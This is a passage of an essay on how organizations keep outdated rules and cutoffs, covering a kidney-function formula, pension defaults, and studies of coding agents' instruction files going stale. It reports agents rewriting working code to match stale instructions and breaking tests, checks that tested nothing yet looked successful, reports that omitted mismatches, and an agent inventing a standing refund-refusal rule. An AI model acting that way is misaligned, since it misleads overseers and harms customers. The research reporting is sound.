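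The correction had its most serious effect where a patient's eligibility depended on a fixed threshold. In the United States, adults who are not yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. With the 2009 formula, a Black patient's estimate reached 20 only when the uncorrected figure was 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3. If that patient was losing 2 units of function a year, the correction delayed the start by about 16 months. With the older coefficient, the uncorrected figure had to fall to 16.5, and the delay was about 21 months.

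Levey's team chose the race coefficient to make estimates more accurate, and on average it improved the fit to their data. There is little sign that anyone chose to make Black patients wait longer for a transplant. That trade-off arose when one group of experts built a formula and another set a threshold, as the departments in Cyert and March's firm each solve their own part of a problem. Software, official guidance and the convenience of one national standard then helped keep the coefficient in place. So did the lack of an agreed replacement, since a hospital that dropped it alone would produce results that other hospitals might misread.

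Most of the pressure to remove the race coefficient from the kidney function formula came from outside the organizations that maintained it. Medical students and doctors questioned why race, a social category, should be used as a proxy for muscle mass. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston stopped using the coefficient in 2017, and other institutions followed in 2020, during a national argument about racism. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology then set up a task force, which considered 26 approaches and in September 2021 recommended a new formula without race.

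The new formula still involves a trade-off. Lesley Inker and colleagues (2021) compared the formulas with direct measurements. The 2009 formula typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 units for Black patients and 0.5 for everyone else. Deleting the coefficient would have made the estimates for Black patients 7.1 units too low. The new formula's estimates are 3.6 units too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for others, so it sacrifices some accuracy for most patients to treat everybody by the same rule. An estimate that is too low can also hurt a patient, for instance by ruling out a drug or a kidney donation. But this time a committee with authority over the question compared the options and published its reasons.

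Replacing the formula did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates in July 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black candidates whom the old formulas had delayed and to apply for corrections. By March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time. Hospitals could make these corrections only because they still had the old test results. A firm that wants to undo the effects of a bad cutoff needs similar records of the cases it decided.

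### The 3 percent pension default

The other number affected far more people, though less severely. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a pension plan in which employees save part of their pay and the employer often adds something. In the 1990s some employers began to enroll new staff automatically, so they had to pick a savings rate for people who didn't choose one. They usually picked 3 percent of pay.

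In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan in April 1998. Employees could choose a different savings rate or leave the plan at any time. Of those hired under automatic enrollment, 86 percent took part, compared with 49 percent of slightly earlier recruits who had to sign up themselves. But about three quarters of the new participants saved exactly 3 percent, the default rate, which few people had picked when they had to choose. Some of these participants would probably have saved more without the default.

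The company added 50 cents for each dollar that longer-serving employees saved, up to 6 percent of pay. Someone who earned 40,000 dollars and saved 3 percent would put in 1,200 dollars a year and receive 600 from the company. At 6 percent, the same person would put in 2,400 and receive 1,200, so staying at 3 percent out of inertia would mean giving up 600 dollars of the employer's money every year.

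Pension specialists often trace the 3 percent to an example in a US tax ruling, but the ruling more plausibly explains how the rate spread than where it began. In Revenue Ruling 98-30, the tax authority confirmed that automatic enrollment was lawful, using the example of an employer that put 3 percent of pay into the plan for new staff who made no other choice. It did not recommend that rate. The ruling appeared in June 1998, two months after the company in Madrian and Shea's study had started using 3 percent, so that company can't have taken the number from it. Still, a cautious employer had an obvious reason to copy the one arrangement that the tax authority had described and approved.

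Employee and employer inertia then reinforced each other. Employees stayed at 3 percent, partly because a default can look like advice. Employers could take the lack of complaints as a sign that 3 percent suited people. They also had reasons to prefer a low rate, since higher savings meant higher employer contributions and they feared a larger deduction would drive people out of the plan. That fear seems to have been exaggerated, since John Beshears and colleagues later found little change in participation at a company that raised its default from 3 to 6 percent.

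Studies like these showed employers what the default was costing, even though employees had not complained. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi (2004) also tested a way around the objection to larger deductions by asking employees to agree in advance to save more each time they got a raise. Congress adopted the idea of gradual increases in 2006, offering employers relief from some pension tests if their default started at 3 percent or more and rose to at least 6 percent over the next few years. This weakened the old 3 percent default but also wrote that figure into law.

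Many employers have since raised their starting rates. A 2022 law requires most new plans to enroll people automatically at a rate of at least 3 percent, and to raise that rate by one percentage point a year until it reaches at least 10 percent.

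## How agents' written instructions pile up and go stale

Researchers could trace changes to the rules at Stanford and the German bank over decades because both organizations dated every change. Software projects now leave similar records of their instructions to coding agents, which write and edit programs. Developers keep these instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the project's repository, a shared folder that stores the code and its past versions. Many repositories are public, but firms seldom publish the instructions their agents use to decide whom to refund or interview. Most of the evidence on how agents' instructions age therefore comes from programming.

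Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular repositories and found one or both of these files in 26.3 percent of them. The median set of instructions was 818 words long. About a third showed signs that some of the text came from a program or another project, or that an AI agent had helped create the file, so even a new file may contain lines that nobody on the project thought about.

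### Files that mostly grow

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked individual instructions through 1,867 public repositories. A program split every version of each file into single instructions and matched them with those in the next version, allowing for light rewording. This gave 247,694 instruction lifetimes. On average, files grew to a peak of 226 percent more instructions than in their first version, though some fast-growing files pull this average up. The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19 percent, and about a quarter of the repositories with a file history lost instructions overall.

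Wholesale rewrites, which remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions in one commit (a saved set of changes), accounted for 67.2 percent of the instructions that disappeared. Files then grew faster than before. In 52 files with long enough records, median growth rose from 2.8 percent per commit before the first rewrite to 4.8 percent afterward. The rewrites evidently removed some useful instructions, because 60 percent of the instructions that developers added back had been cut in a rewrite. The German bank's rulebook had a similar history, with hundreds of single changes and then a general overhaul.

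Other studies disagree about how often people revisit these files. Zarzycki found that 81.8 percent of instruction sets had changed since their creation. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), 24 of 100 files had never changed, although work on their projects had continued. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found only one recorded modification for 40.4 percent of the files they analyzed. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, studied repositories from 27 private companies and found that developers had never changed 73.8 percent of the AI configuration files after first saving them, the highest share in these studies. Those files include reusable commands and agent definitions, not just general instructions, which may explain part of the difference. A company's internal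 project may also have nobody who notices mistakes, whereas popular public projects attract many volunteers who do.

### Why a line stays when nobody remembers its reason

Chakrabarti explains the growth with a simple model. A careful developer deletes an instruction only after recovering the reason for it and finding that the instruction is surplus. Let a be the number of commits since someone added the instruction. The chance that someone deletes it at that point is then

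h(a) = ρ(a) × s(a),

where ρ(a) is the chance that the reason is still recoverable and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is surplus. Suppose that recovery gets harder at a constant rate, so that ρ(a) = e^(−ba). Fitted to the repositories, b is 0.222, which means that the chance of recovering a reason falls by about a fifth with each commit and by half after 3.1 commits. The estimate for s is 0.072. An instruction then has a 5.8 percent chance of deletion at the first commit after its arrival, 0.8 percent at the tenth and less than 0.1 percent at the twentieth.

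To survive forever, the instruction has to escape deletion at every commit:

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × … ≈ 0.745.

This product would fall to zero if the risk stayed constant, however small. Here each risk is about four fifths of the one before, so all the future risks add up to 0.29, and 74.5 percent of instructions are never deleted.

If developers add ten instructions per commit, in the long run they delete about 2.5 per commit, so the file keeps growing by about 7.5. If they never forgot why an instruction was there, each instruction's risk of deletion would stay at 7.2 percent per commit, the average instruction would last about 14 commits, and the file would level off.

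| Commits so far | Instructions added | Left in the file if reasons fade | Left in the file if nobody forgets a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 85 | 73 |
| 50 | 500 | 384 | 136 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 757 | 139 |

These figures leave out complete rewrites, which in practice interrupt the growth. The file can grow this way even if the task stays the same.

The repositories record deletions but not what anyone remembered, so they can't show directly that forgetting causes the decline. Old instructions might also survive because people have checked them and they work, an ambiguity also found in the records of human rules. Chakrabarti tested several other explanations. Older instructions disappear more slowly than newer ones, the opposite of what should happen if instructions mostly disappeared because they went out of date. The curve expected if the decline came only from badly written instructions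 being deleted early fits the data worse. People were also 1.33 times as likely to delete an instruction they had written themselves as one by somebody else. That fits the model, since people should remember their own reasons longest, but it would also fit a truce in which people leave each other's lines alone.

A newcomer can seldom learn from these files why an instruction was written. Chakrabarti found phrases such as "because" or "so that" in only 0.9 percent of instructions. Zarzycki used language models to look for any kind of reason and still found none in 74.0 percent of directives. Only 10.8 percent of repositories had any instruction that cited an incident or other evidence.

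A team that doesn't know the reasons for its instructions can't reliably tell which ones it needs by removing one line at a time and seeing what breaks. Suppose the shop's file says both "never promise a refund date" and "do not say when the money will arrive". Removing either line changes nothing, because the other covers for it, but deleting both removes the rule against promising a date. To rule out every such overlap, the team would have to test every combination of lines. The median file in Chakrabarti's data ended with 39 instructions, which can form about 550 billion combinations.

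### An experiment with recorded reasons

Chakrabarti then tested whether written reasons would stop the growth. The tasks had hidden requirements that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or writing a set number of paragraphs. One language model, the maintainer, had to discover these requirements by adding and deleting instructions, and a second model did the task using those instructions. A program then checked some of the requirements and returned vague complaints, such as that the word count was off. Each round began with a new maintainer that had no memory of earlier rounds.

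In one version, maintainers attached a comment to each instruction. The comment recorded the failure that had prompted the instruction, a guess about the hidden requirement, and what would disprove the guess. Later maintainers read these comments, but the model doing the task never saw them.

After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the files without comments were on average 211.3 percent larger than the original set of instructions, while the files with comments were 1.4 percent larger. Both kinds met 44.0 percent of the hidden requirements. The files were small, though, with an average of 2.2 instructions in the original sets and 6.6 in the final uncommented files. Chakrabarti ran this version only once, and the margin of error on the 211.3 percent is about 105 points either way. The original instructions met 85.6 percent of the requirements, so the maintainers had learned only about half of what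 there was to learn.

A shorter experiment, with 15 rounds on 64 tasks and three repetitions, makes the result harder to interpret. It compared the size of the instructions with that of the smallest set that had passed a separate check.

| What the maintainer did with comments | Size relative to the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|
| Wrote none and read none | 56.0% larger |
| Wrote them but never read them | 35.9% larger |
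| Read comments from other tasks | 0.2% smaller |
| Read comments from its own task | 12.7% larger |

Irrelevant comments kept the files at least as small as relevant ones did, so a small file is weak evidence that anyone recovered a reason. Perhaps reading about many failed guesses makes maintainers more willing to delete things in general. Not every irrelevant comment works, since generic remarks in the 51-round experiment still left files 147.9 percent too large. Maintainers who read comments from other tasks also met 5.1 percentage points fewer of the hidden requirements than those who read comments from their own task. Relevant reasons therefore seem to help maintainers choose what to delete, but these results don't show that maintainers need reasons to delete anything at all.

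The comments also had to be specific. Almost all of the benefit disappeared when maintainers wrote free-form notes instead of filling in the fixed fields. Better models did not solve the problem. Without comments, the files Claude Opus 5 maintained ended 571.9 percent too large, compared with 67.7 percent for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Comments reduced the excess for Opus 5 by 351 percentage points, but its files were still more than three times as large as the original instructions.

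In a small trial on 11 real files, a model used the project's history to reconstruct the reasons for each instruction. A maintainer with those reasons deleted 17.1 percent of the instructions, while one without them deleted 6.0 percent. An agent working from the more heavily pruned files also complied better with the instructions the projects themselves had kept, at 44.2 percent compared with 37.6 percent.

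### How much of the text is wrong

An instruction file can grow without becoming inaccurate. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on the instruction files of 356 repositories. In 23.0 percent of the repositories, it flagged at least one reference to a function, file or other piece of code that no longer existed. But the flagged references made up only 1.27 percent of all references, and when one researcher examined 50 of them by hand, 32 had been flagged correctly. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0 percent as a sign that such checks are feasible rather than as a precise rate.

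Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, report better results for simple facts. They checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are and estimated that about 2.2 percent were wrong. When code changes made correct statements wrong, developers or their agents fixed 61 percent of them, mostly in the same commit. However, the study followed the typical statement for less than two months, and statements that nobody fixed immediately tended to stay wrong.

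Rules about how parts of a program may depend on each other fared worse. Of 184 such rules, the existing code already broke 18 percent on the day they were written, and it still broke nearly all of those at the end of the study. Many were probably meant as goals rather than descriptions of the code. One rule prohibited agents from using a certain design library because "we are actively removing it". The code used the library in 132 places when the rule was written and in 74 places later. An agent that finds code breaking a rule can't always tell whether the team has dropped an old rule or hasn't yet carried out a new one.

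Some projects also keep several instruction files for different agents. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic in such files and found that 16.1 percent gave divergent guidance. In the location-tracking app Dawarich, AGENTS.md specified one tool for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md required another.

### What agents do with an outdated line

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written standard that contradicted the working code around it. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it called for worse code, such as storing amounts of money in a form that causes rounding errors. In a further comparison, agents with a correct standard always chose the better form, agents with no standard chose it 33 percent of the time by working from the code, and agents with an outdated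 standard never chose it.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, examined the same conflict in more detail. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might call for print statements where the code used a logging tool. They tested each of 16 kinds of convention in both directions, so a general preference for one style could not explain the results. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI each added a feature to every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

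In the 160 runs without the sentence, 90.1 percent of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2 percent followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of its 80 runs, yet 86.2 percent of its choices in those runs followed the file. Codex CLI pointed out the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it changed working code to match the file, and 17 of those rewrites broke tests that came with the project.

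The extra sentence told the agents to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each conflict. With it, the agents followed the code in 91.4 percent of their choices. Neither agent rewrote existing code to match the file, all the tests passed, and both agents reported conflicts in every run.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two kinds of text reach the model. The software presents an instruction file as a message to obey, and it presents code as tool output because the model has to open a file to see it. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that an attacker can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. An outdated instruction therefore outranks the code that contradicts it. The added sentence works because it is also an instruction and deals with this specific conflict.

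The account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. An agent might follow the file because it assumes, as a new employee might, that the file states what the team currently wants, and the added sentence would correct that assumption equally well. A better test would put the same line in a tool's output and see whether it lost its influence. The added sentence would also cause problems in projects like the one that was removing its design library, because an agent that followed the existing code would keep adding uses of the library.

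### Extra work that the result does not show

In those experiments a reviewer could see the effect in the finished code. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied outdated lines whose effects were harder to see. They took three lines from active projects, each correct until the code changed: a command for running tests, the location of a file, and a procedure for adding a component. In 732 runs, two Claude models fixed 22 bugs with each line left outdated, corrected or removed.

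The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, regardless of what was in the file. But they used the old location in 78 of 80 runs with the outdated test command and in 55 of 80 with the outdated procedure. They never used it in the 84 runs with the outdated file location, because no task required that location.

The test command ran no tests because the old folder no longer existed, but the agents had shortened its output in a way that made the computer report success. In 19 of 40 runs, the stronger model's first check of its repair tested nothing. That model used about 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the correct one, though this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Mehtiyev and colleagues found no clear overall difference in effort for the other lines or for the weaker model.

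Agents used an outdated location in 133 runs and recovered in 130 of them. Only 21 of their final reports mentioned the mismatch, and none recommended correcting the file. No agent in any of the 732 runs edited it. Nobody had told them to, since their task was to fix a bug, but most agents get tasks of this kind, so each one works around the outdated line and leaves it in the file for the next agent.

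Correcting the line prevented all use of the old locations. Removing it prevented most use, but agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs of the procedure case. Without the test command, the stronger model needed as many calls as it did with the outdated command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Mohammadi and colleagues found that deleting a bad standard is better than keeping it, and these results show that correcting it can be better still.

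### What must hold for refunds, hiring and credit

All these experiments concern instructions about coding conventions, folders and commands. None of those instructions covers how to weigh one person's interests against another's, so applying the results to ethical trade-offs is an inference.

The account of how files grow depends least on the subject, because it assumes only that people add a line after each visible failure, seldom record why, and later hesitate to delete it. Suppose a customer of the kitchenware shop claims twice for the same mixer, and someone adds "refuse second claims within 90 days". An honest customer who is refused under that rule may simply leave, so no visible failure prompts anyone to soften it. If most additions follow discovered frauds, the agent will become stricter over the years without anyone deciding that it should. The speed could be very different from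 Chakrabarti's estimate, which counts commits, not time. A busy programming team may make three commits in an afternoon, while a refund file that changes four times a year would take about nine months to reach the same number.

Reasons may also last longer in some fields than in others. A bank that expects a regulator to question its credit rules has more cause to record its reasons than a shop with a refund policy. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a test for people and programs that build agents, simulates a case closer to the shop's. A simulated support manager at an online retailer hands over company records that partly contradict each other, and she knows a few rules that aren't written down. If a real policy starts out like that, some of the reasons for it may be missing from the first version of the file.

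The file also has to contain the trade-off. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, found instructions on testing in 75.9 percent of coding agents' files but on security in only 14.8 percent. Researchers have begun to look for values in such files, as in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026), and *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) discusses AGENTS.md as a possible place for ethical instructions. A firm's agent may also get its trade-offs from other sources, including its own memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of invented scenarios for testing agents' memories, includes an agent that reads a forum post about dishonest customers and turns it into a standing procedure of automatically declining refund-only requests from accounts with a return rate above 15 percent. Such a rule could stay in force after the reasons for it no longer hold, even though nobody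 at the firm wrote it.

An outdated refund rule may do less damage than an outdated coding rule, because agents probably follow refund rules less faithfully when a customer argues back. In an experiment in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), company policy required a support agent to offer a service credit before paying a refund. The agents could nearly always retrieve the policy. But once the customer had declined an earlier offer and asked for a refund, they recorded the required offer in only 20, 14 and 20 of 30 trials under three set-ups. Only customers who push back would benefit from this, though, because agents would still apply the outdated rule in full to everyone else.

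The biggest difference is that nothing in the shop's systems shows that a value is outdated. A missing folder produces an error, and Claude Code could compare the instruction about print statements with the code in front of it, but a cutoff of 0.2 keeps working after the reasons for it no longer apply. The shop's closest equivalent to existing code is its record of recent decisions, but if the agent made those decisions with the same cutoff, they will be consistent with it. For the same reason, Xu and Wu's sentence can't be safely adapted for the shop. An agent told to follow past practice over the written rule would copy any errors in past decisions.

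A conflict could become visible if clerks still handled some claims. The clerks might for years have paid claims from customers with new addresses, while the file still said to refuse them. If the agent behaved as Claude Code did, it would mention the discrepancy in its report and refuse such a claim.

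## What makes a firm look for a better way

An outdated cutoff produces no error message, so the shop will keep its 0.2 until somebody has a reason to look for something better. Cyert and March thought this reason was usually disappointing results. People in a firm compare performance with an aspiration level, which Greve (2003), in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*, describes as the "borderline between perceived success and failure". They carry on as before until results fall below that line, and then begin what Cyert and March called problemistic search, the search for a new way of working that will bring results back up.

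This kind of search is narrow. People look first near the symptom and near what they already do, and look further only if that fails. They consider one option at a time and stop at the first that seems good enough. Suppose refund losses at the shop go over budget. Finance would probably look at the refund rule before the warehouse, even if careless packing was breaking the dishes. If lowering the cutoff to 0.15 brought losses back within budget, the search would end there, and nobody would find out whether more careful packing and a cutoff of 0.4 would have suited everyone better.

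For thirty years the theory had little data behind it. INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020) recounts that in 1993 Henrich Greve noticed he could test it with figures on radio stations' market share and format changes. His later review, *Structuring the situation* (2023), puts the evidence at well over 200 studies. Most measure profitability and look for large responses, such as new products or more research spending. They strongly support the idea that firms change more when profits disappoint. A smaller number of studies found similar responses to narrower goals, for instance that accidents lead to better safety.

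The evidence that people look near the symptom first is weaker. Most studies of local search did not separate searches triggered by a problem from routine research and development. Local search is also often more efficient, so firms might prefer it anyway. Greve, citing a 2018 review by Hart Posen and colleagues, *Renewing Research on Problemistic Search*, says researchers still have much to learn about how firms respond to poor results.

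Poor results don't always lead to search. A manager with several measures to choose from can pay attention to the flattering one. Greve describes research that found firms were less likely to sell a failed acquisition when only the current chief executive could be blamed for it. Fear can have a similar effect. In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) studied 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. When returns fell below a firm's own past level, the smallest firms invested less in their factories, while the largest either invested more or showed no clear response. They suggest that managers of small firms saw low returns as a step toward failure. Their data cover factory investment rather than search itself, but a small kitchenware shop might also become more cautious after a bad year.

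### When the standard moves with the results

Suppose the shop's clerks cost 4 dollars per claim and wrongly refused 3 percent of honest claims, while the agent costs 1 dollar per claim and wrongly refuses 5 percent. With 400 honest claims a week, wrongful refusals rise from 12 to 20. If the shop records the cost per claim but not the wrongful refusals, the manager sees only that the cost has fallen and doesn't look for a better way.

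The shop might prefer the agent even if it knew about the eight extra wrongful refusals a week. Its cutoff implies that each one costs 15 dollars, so together they cost 120 dollars a week, and the agent saves at least 1,200. But if the shop had searched, it might have found a way to keep nearly all of that saving without turning away more honest customers. Greve notes that once an organization puts a number on a goal, decision makers tend to overlook whatever the number leaves out. Similarly, the coding agents' success at fixing bugs despite outdated instructions hid the work they wasted.

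Measuring wrongful refusals would help, though less if they rise slowly, because people get used to worse results. Researchers usually describe this with the formula

A_t = αA_{t−1} + (1 − α)P_{t−1}

where A_t is the aspiration level in the current period, P_{t−1} is performance in the previous one, and α is the weight on the old aspiration level. If α is close to 1, standards hardly move. If it is close to 0, last month's result becomes this month's standard.

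For wrongful refusals, A is the rate that the manager has come to regard as normal, and the shortfall G is the amount by which the actual rate exceeds it. If the actual rate rises by r percentage points every month, subtracting A_t from P_t gives

G_t = r + αG_{t−1}.

Each month's shortfall is that month's rise, r, plus a fraction, α, of the previous month's shortfall. If the shortfall starts at zero and r stays constant, it approaches r / (1 − α) and never exceeds it. If wrongful refusals rise by 0.1 percentage points a month and α is 0.8, the shortfall stays below half a point, whether refusals eventually reach 5 percent or 15 percent.

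| α, per month | Shortfall after a slow rise from 3% to 5% over 20 months | Shortfall in the month of a sudden jump from 3% to 5% | Shortfall six months after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 points | 2 points | 0.03 points |
| 0.8 | 0.5 points | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 2 points | 1.1 points |

With about 1,700 honest claims a month, chance alone would typically throw the rate off by half a point, so a manager whose α is 0.8 could easily mistake the slow rise for noise. The sudden jump is hard to miss, but even that starts to look normal if nobody acts on it within a few months.

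How fast real firms adjust seems to vary by industry. Audia and Greve's best-fitting values of α for shipbuilders were between 0.1 and 0.3, which they consider fairly fast, but those values are for yearly figures and correspond to roughly 0.83 to 0.90 a month. In *Sticky Aspirations*, Greve (2002) found that radio stations mostly adjusted slowly, and in his simulation the slow adjusters performed better. In *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, Mezias and colleagues confirmed in the field that new aspiration levels depend on both the old level and recent performance.

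We should be careful about applying this to wrongful refusals. *Structuring the situation* notes a gap in the research on whether aspiration levels also adapt for goals other than profitability. A manager might hold on to a moral standard longer than a financial one, or never have had a standard for wrongful refusals.

### Getting better at the old way

When a search does start, its success depends on whether anyone in the firm knows of an alternative. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguished exploitation, refining what a firm already does, from exploration, trying things whose value is uncertain. Exploitation usually brings results sooner and more reliably, so a firm that learns from experience tends to do more and more of it. This works well for a while but can be disastrous when conditions change.

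March illustrated the problem with a simulated organization that had a shared "code" of beliefs about the world. Members gradually adopted the code, and the code absorbed beliefs from members whose views were more accurate. When members adopted the code quickly, the organization ended up knowing less. Only people who still disagreed with the code could correct it, and fast learners stopped disagreeing before their knowledge could be added to it. Some staff turnover could help for the same reason. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they hadn't yet picked up the code's mistakes.

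An agent that loads the refund rules before every session resembles an extremely fast learner in this model. The clerk who made exceptions for customers who had moved was a slow learner, and the shop could have learned from her. The comparison isn't exact, because a language model also brings a lot of outside knowledge, some of which may contradict the shop's rules. But the shop benefits from a contradiction only if the agent reports it and somebody reads the report.

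Practice creates a further obstacle, the competency trap that Levitt and March described and some of the card players fell into. Suppose a clerk needs four minutes per claim with the old procedure. A new one takes seven minutes in the first month and a minute less each month until it takes two. By the end of the eighth month it would have saved more time than it had lost, but a manager who judged it after two months would see only that it was slower.

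A language model can follow a new procedure right away, which should weaken the trap. But if the shop has spent a year adjusting the agent's instructions, tools and checks to suit the old refund rule, a new rule will cause errors that the old one no longer does. Each further adjustment makes an untested alternative look worse by comparison.

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) argue in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* that organizational learning is rich because people engage with their surroundings and develop diverse patterns of action. They expect automation to narrow this learning. If machine learning replaces human decisions, a firm may end up with less variety in its routines and less knowledge of why they work. For example, a few years after the clerks have left the shop, perhaps nobody will remember that a mismatched address usually means the customer has moved.

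That argument is theoretical, but there is some related evidence from writing. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) lists more uniform output among the drawbacks of delegating to AI, citing a 2024 study by Padmakumar and He of people who wrote essays with a language model. Similar essays are only weak evidence that firms' refund procedures would become similar, though. A firm could also run several versions of an agent to keep some variety.

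### Who notices the errors

Search also depends on somebody noticing that results are bad. If the people who review an agent's work miss its errors, its performance will look better than it is. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group tested whether what an agent is called affects how well managers catch its errors. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, they gave each of 1,261 managers and executives in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review the same five documents, which contained errors. The researchers randomly told each participant that the documents were written by an AI tool, an AI employee called Alex-3, or a human employee called Alex.

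Across all 813 reliable responses, labeling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no significant difference. The label did matter for managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organization charts, about 23 percent of the sample. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that in this group, people who thought they were checking an AI employee's work caught about 16 percent fewer errors than people who thought they were checking a tool's. They were also more likely to ask for someone else to check it. An earlier summary, BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), gives a figure of 18 percent and doesn't mention that the effect was confined to a subgroup.

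The later account is more cautious and probably the better guide. If the same 23 percent applies to the reliable responses, the subgroup had only about 60 people per label, and an effect that appears in one subgroup could be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether putting agents on the chart made these managers less careful, because their employers made that choice and may differ from other employers in other ways.

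One manager told the researchers that when something goes wrong with an AI agent called Kevin, people at the company say "Kevin made a mistake" and ask why he did. This is an example of looking near the symptom. If Kevin refused an honest customer because the cutoff was 0.2, employees might rewrite its instructions on politeness or replace it with a newer model, and leave the cutoff unchanged.

Checking may be weakest on difficult cases. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people check AI output less when they are short of time or the work is complex, which is also when errors are most likely. At the shop, the difficult cases would include ambiguous claims near the cutoff.

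### When competitors use the same model

A firm with no reason for concern in its own history may still look for a better way if it notices that its competitors do better. The shipbuilders, however, responded to their own past returns but not to those of other shipbuilders, whereas Greve had earlier found that radio stations responded strongly to their peers. When firms do respond to their peers, the comparison helps only if some of those peers do things differently.

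In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) modeled firms that hire from the same pool and rank candidates either with the same algorithm or through independent evaluations. They showed that the firms can make worse hires overall if they all use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any one firm's evaluation. A good candidate whom one firm underrates may impress the next if they evaluate independently, but firms that share an algorithm all underrate the same person. Each firm may still do better by using the algorithm whatever the others do, so none has a reason to stop.

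Using different vendors may not bring back much variety. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. But models that make similar errors may still have different values. The experiments on fairness and risk described earlier found large differences between models, so two shops with different models could still treat customers differently.

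A model of search by Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, helps to show what firms lose when everyone does the same thing. In this model, many people each choose an option that pays between 0 and 1. In every period, each option has a probability q of getting a new random payoff. Anyone whose payoff is below their aspiration level switches to another option at random. If everyone has the same fixed target, the best one is

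c = 1 / (1 + √q).

When payoffs rarely change (q = 0.01), people should hold out for about 0.91. When they change more often (q = 0.25), people should accept 0.67, because a better option probably wouldn't last long enough to justify the search. People who instead aim to match their peers' average do just as well in the long run, without needing to know q.

Comparison with peers works well in the model, where people use different options. But if every kitchenware shop used the same agent with the same settings, each shop's results would equal the average and every shop would be satisfied. If the payoff of the shared option then fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the average would fall with it and no shop would search, whereas with a fixed target of 0.67 they all would. Denrell and colleagues don't discuss this case, and real shops would differ at least in the instructions they gave the agent. Still, it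 suggests that benchmarking against competitors becomes less informative as more of them buy the same product.

### Why AI might lead firms to search more

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, are more optimistic. In *Power and Prediction* (2022), they argue that people often follow fixed rules because they can't predict well enough to decide each case separately. Travelers who can't predict traffic or security lines follow a rule of arriving early, and airports have built shops and lounges for them to wait in. Better predictions would let travelers decide when to leave for each flight. In general, better prediction makes it worthwhile to turn rules back into decisions, and then somebody has to judge how much each outcome matters.

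Suppose the shop used to refuse every claim that came without a photograph, because clerks had no other way to spot fraud. A good fraud score lets the shop judge each claim separately, but it then has to choose a cutoff, and so decide how bad it is to pay a fraudulent claim compared with refusing an honest one. The photograph rule also implied a trade-off between these mistakes, but nobody had to think about it.

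In this account, a new opportunity can start a search even when results are fine, a possibility that the theory of problemistic search leaves out. The account's weakness is that the shop can skip the judgment. If the shop accepts the software vendor's default cutoff of 0.2, it only replaces a fixed rule about photographs with a fixed rule about scores.

AI also makes alternatives faster to try. The shop could run last year's claims through the agent overnight with ten different cutoffs, where clerks would have needed months. It would learn which customers it would have refused under each cutoff, but not how many of them were honest or would have come back. To find that out, the shop would still need to investigate some claims and try some of the cutoffs on real customers.

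Lower costs don't guarantee that firms will experiment. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2022), in *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, studied A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Relatively few start-ups had adopted such tests, although software had made them much cheaper and adopters performed 30 to 100 percent better after a year.

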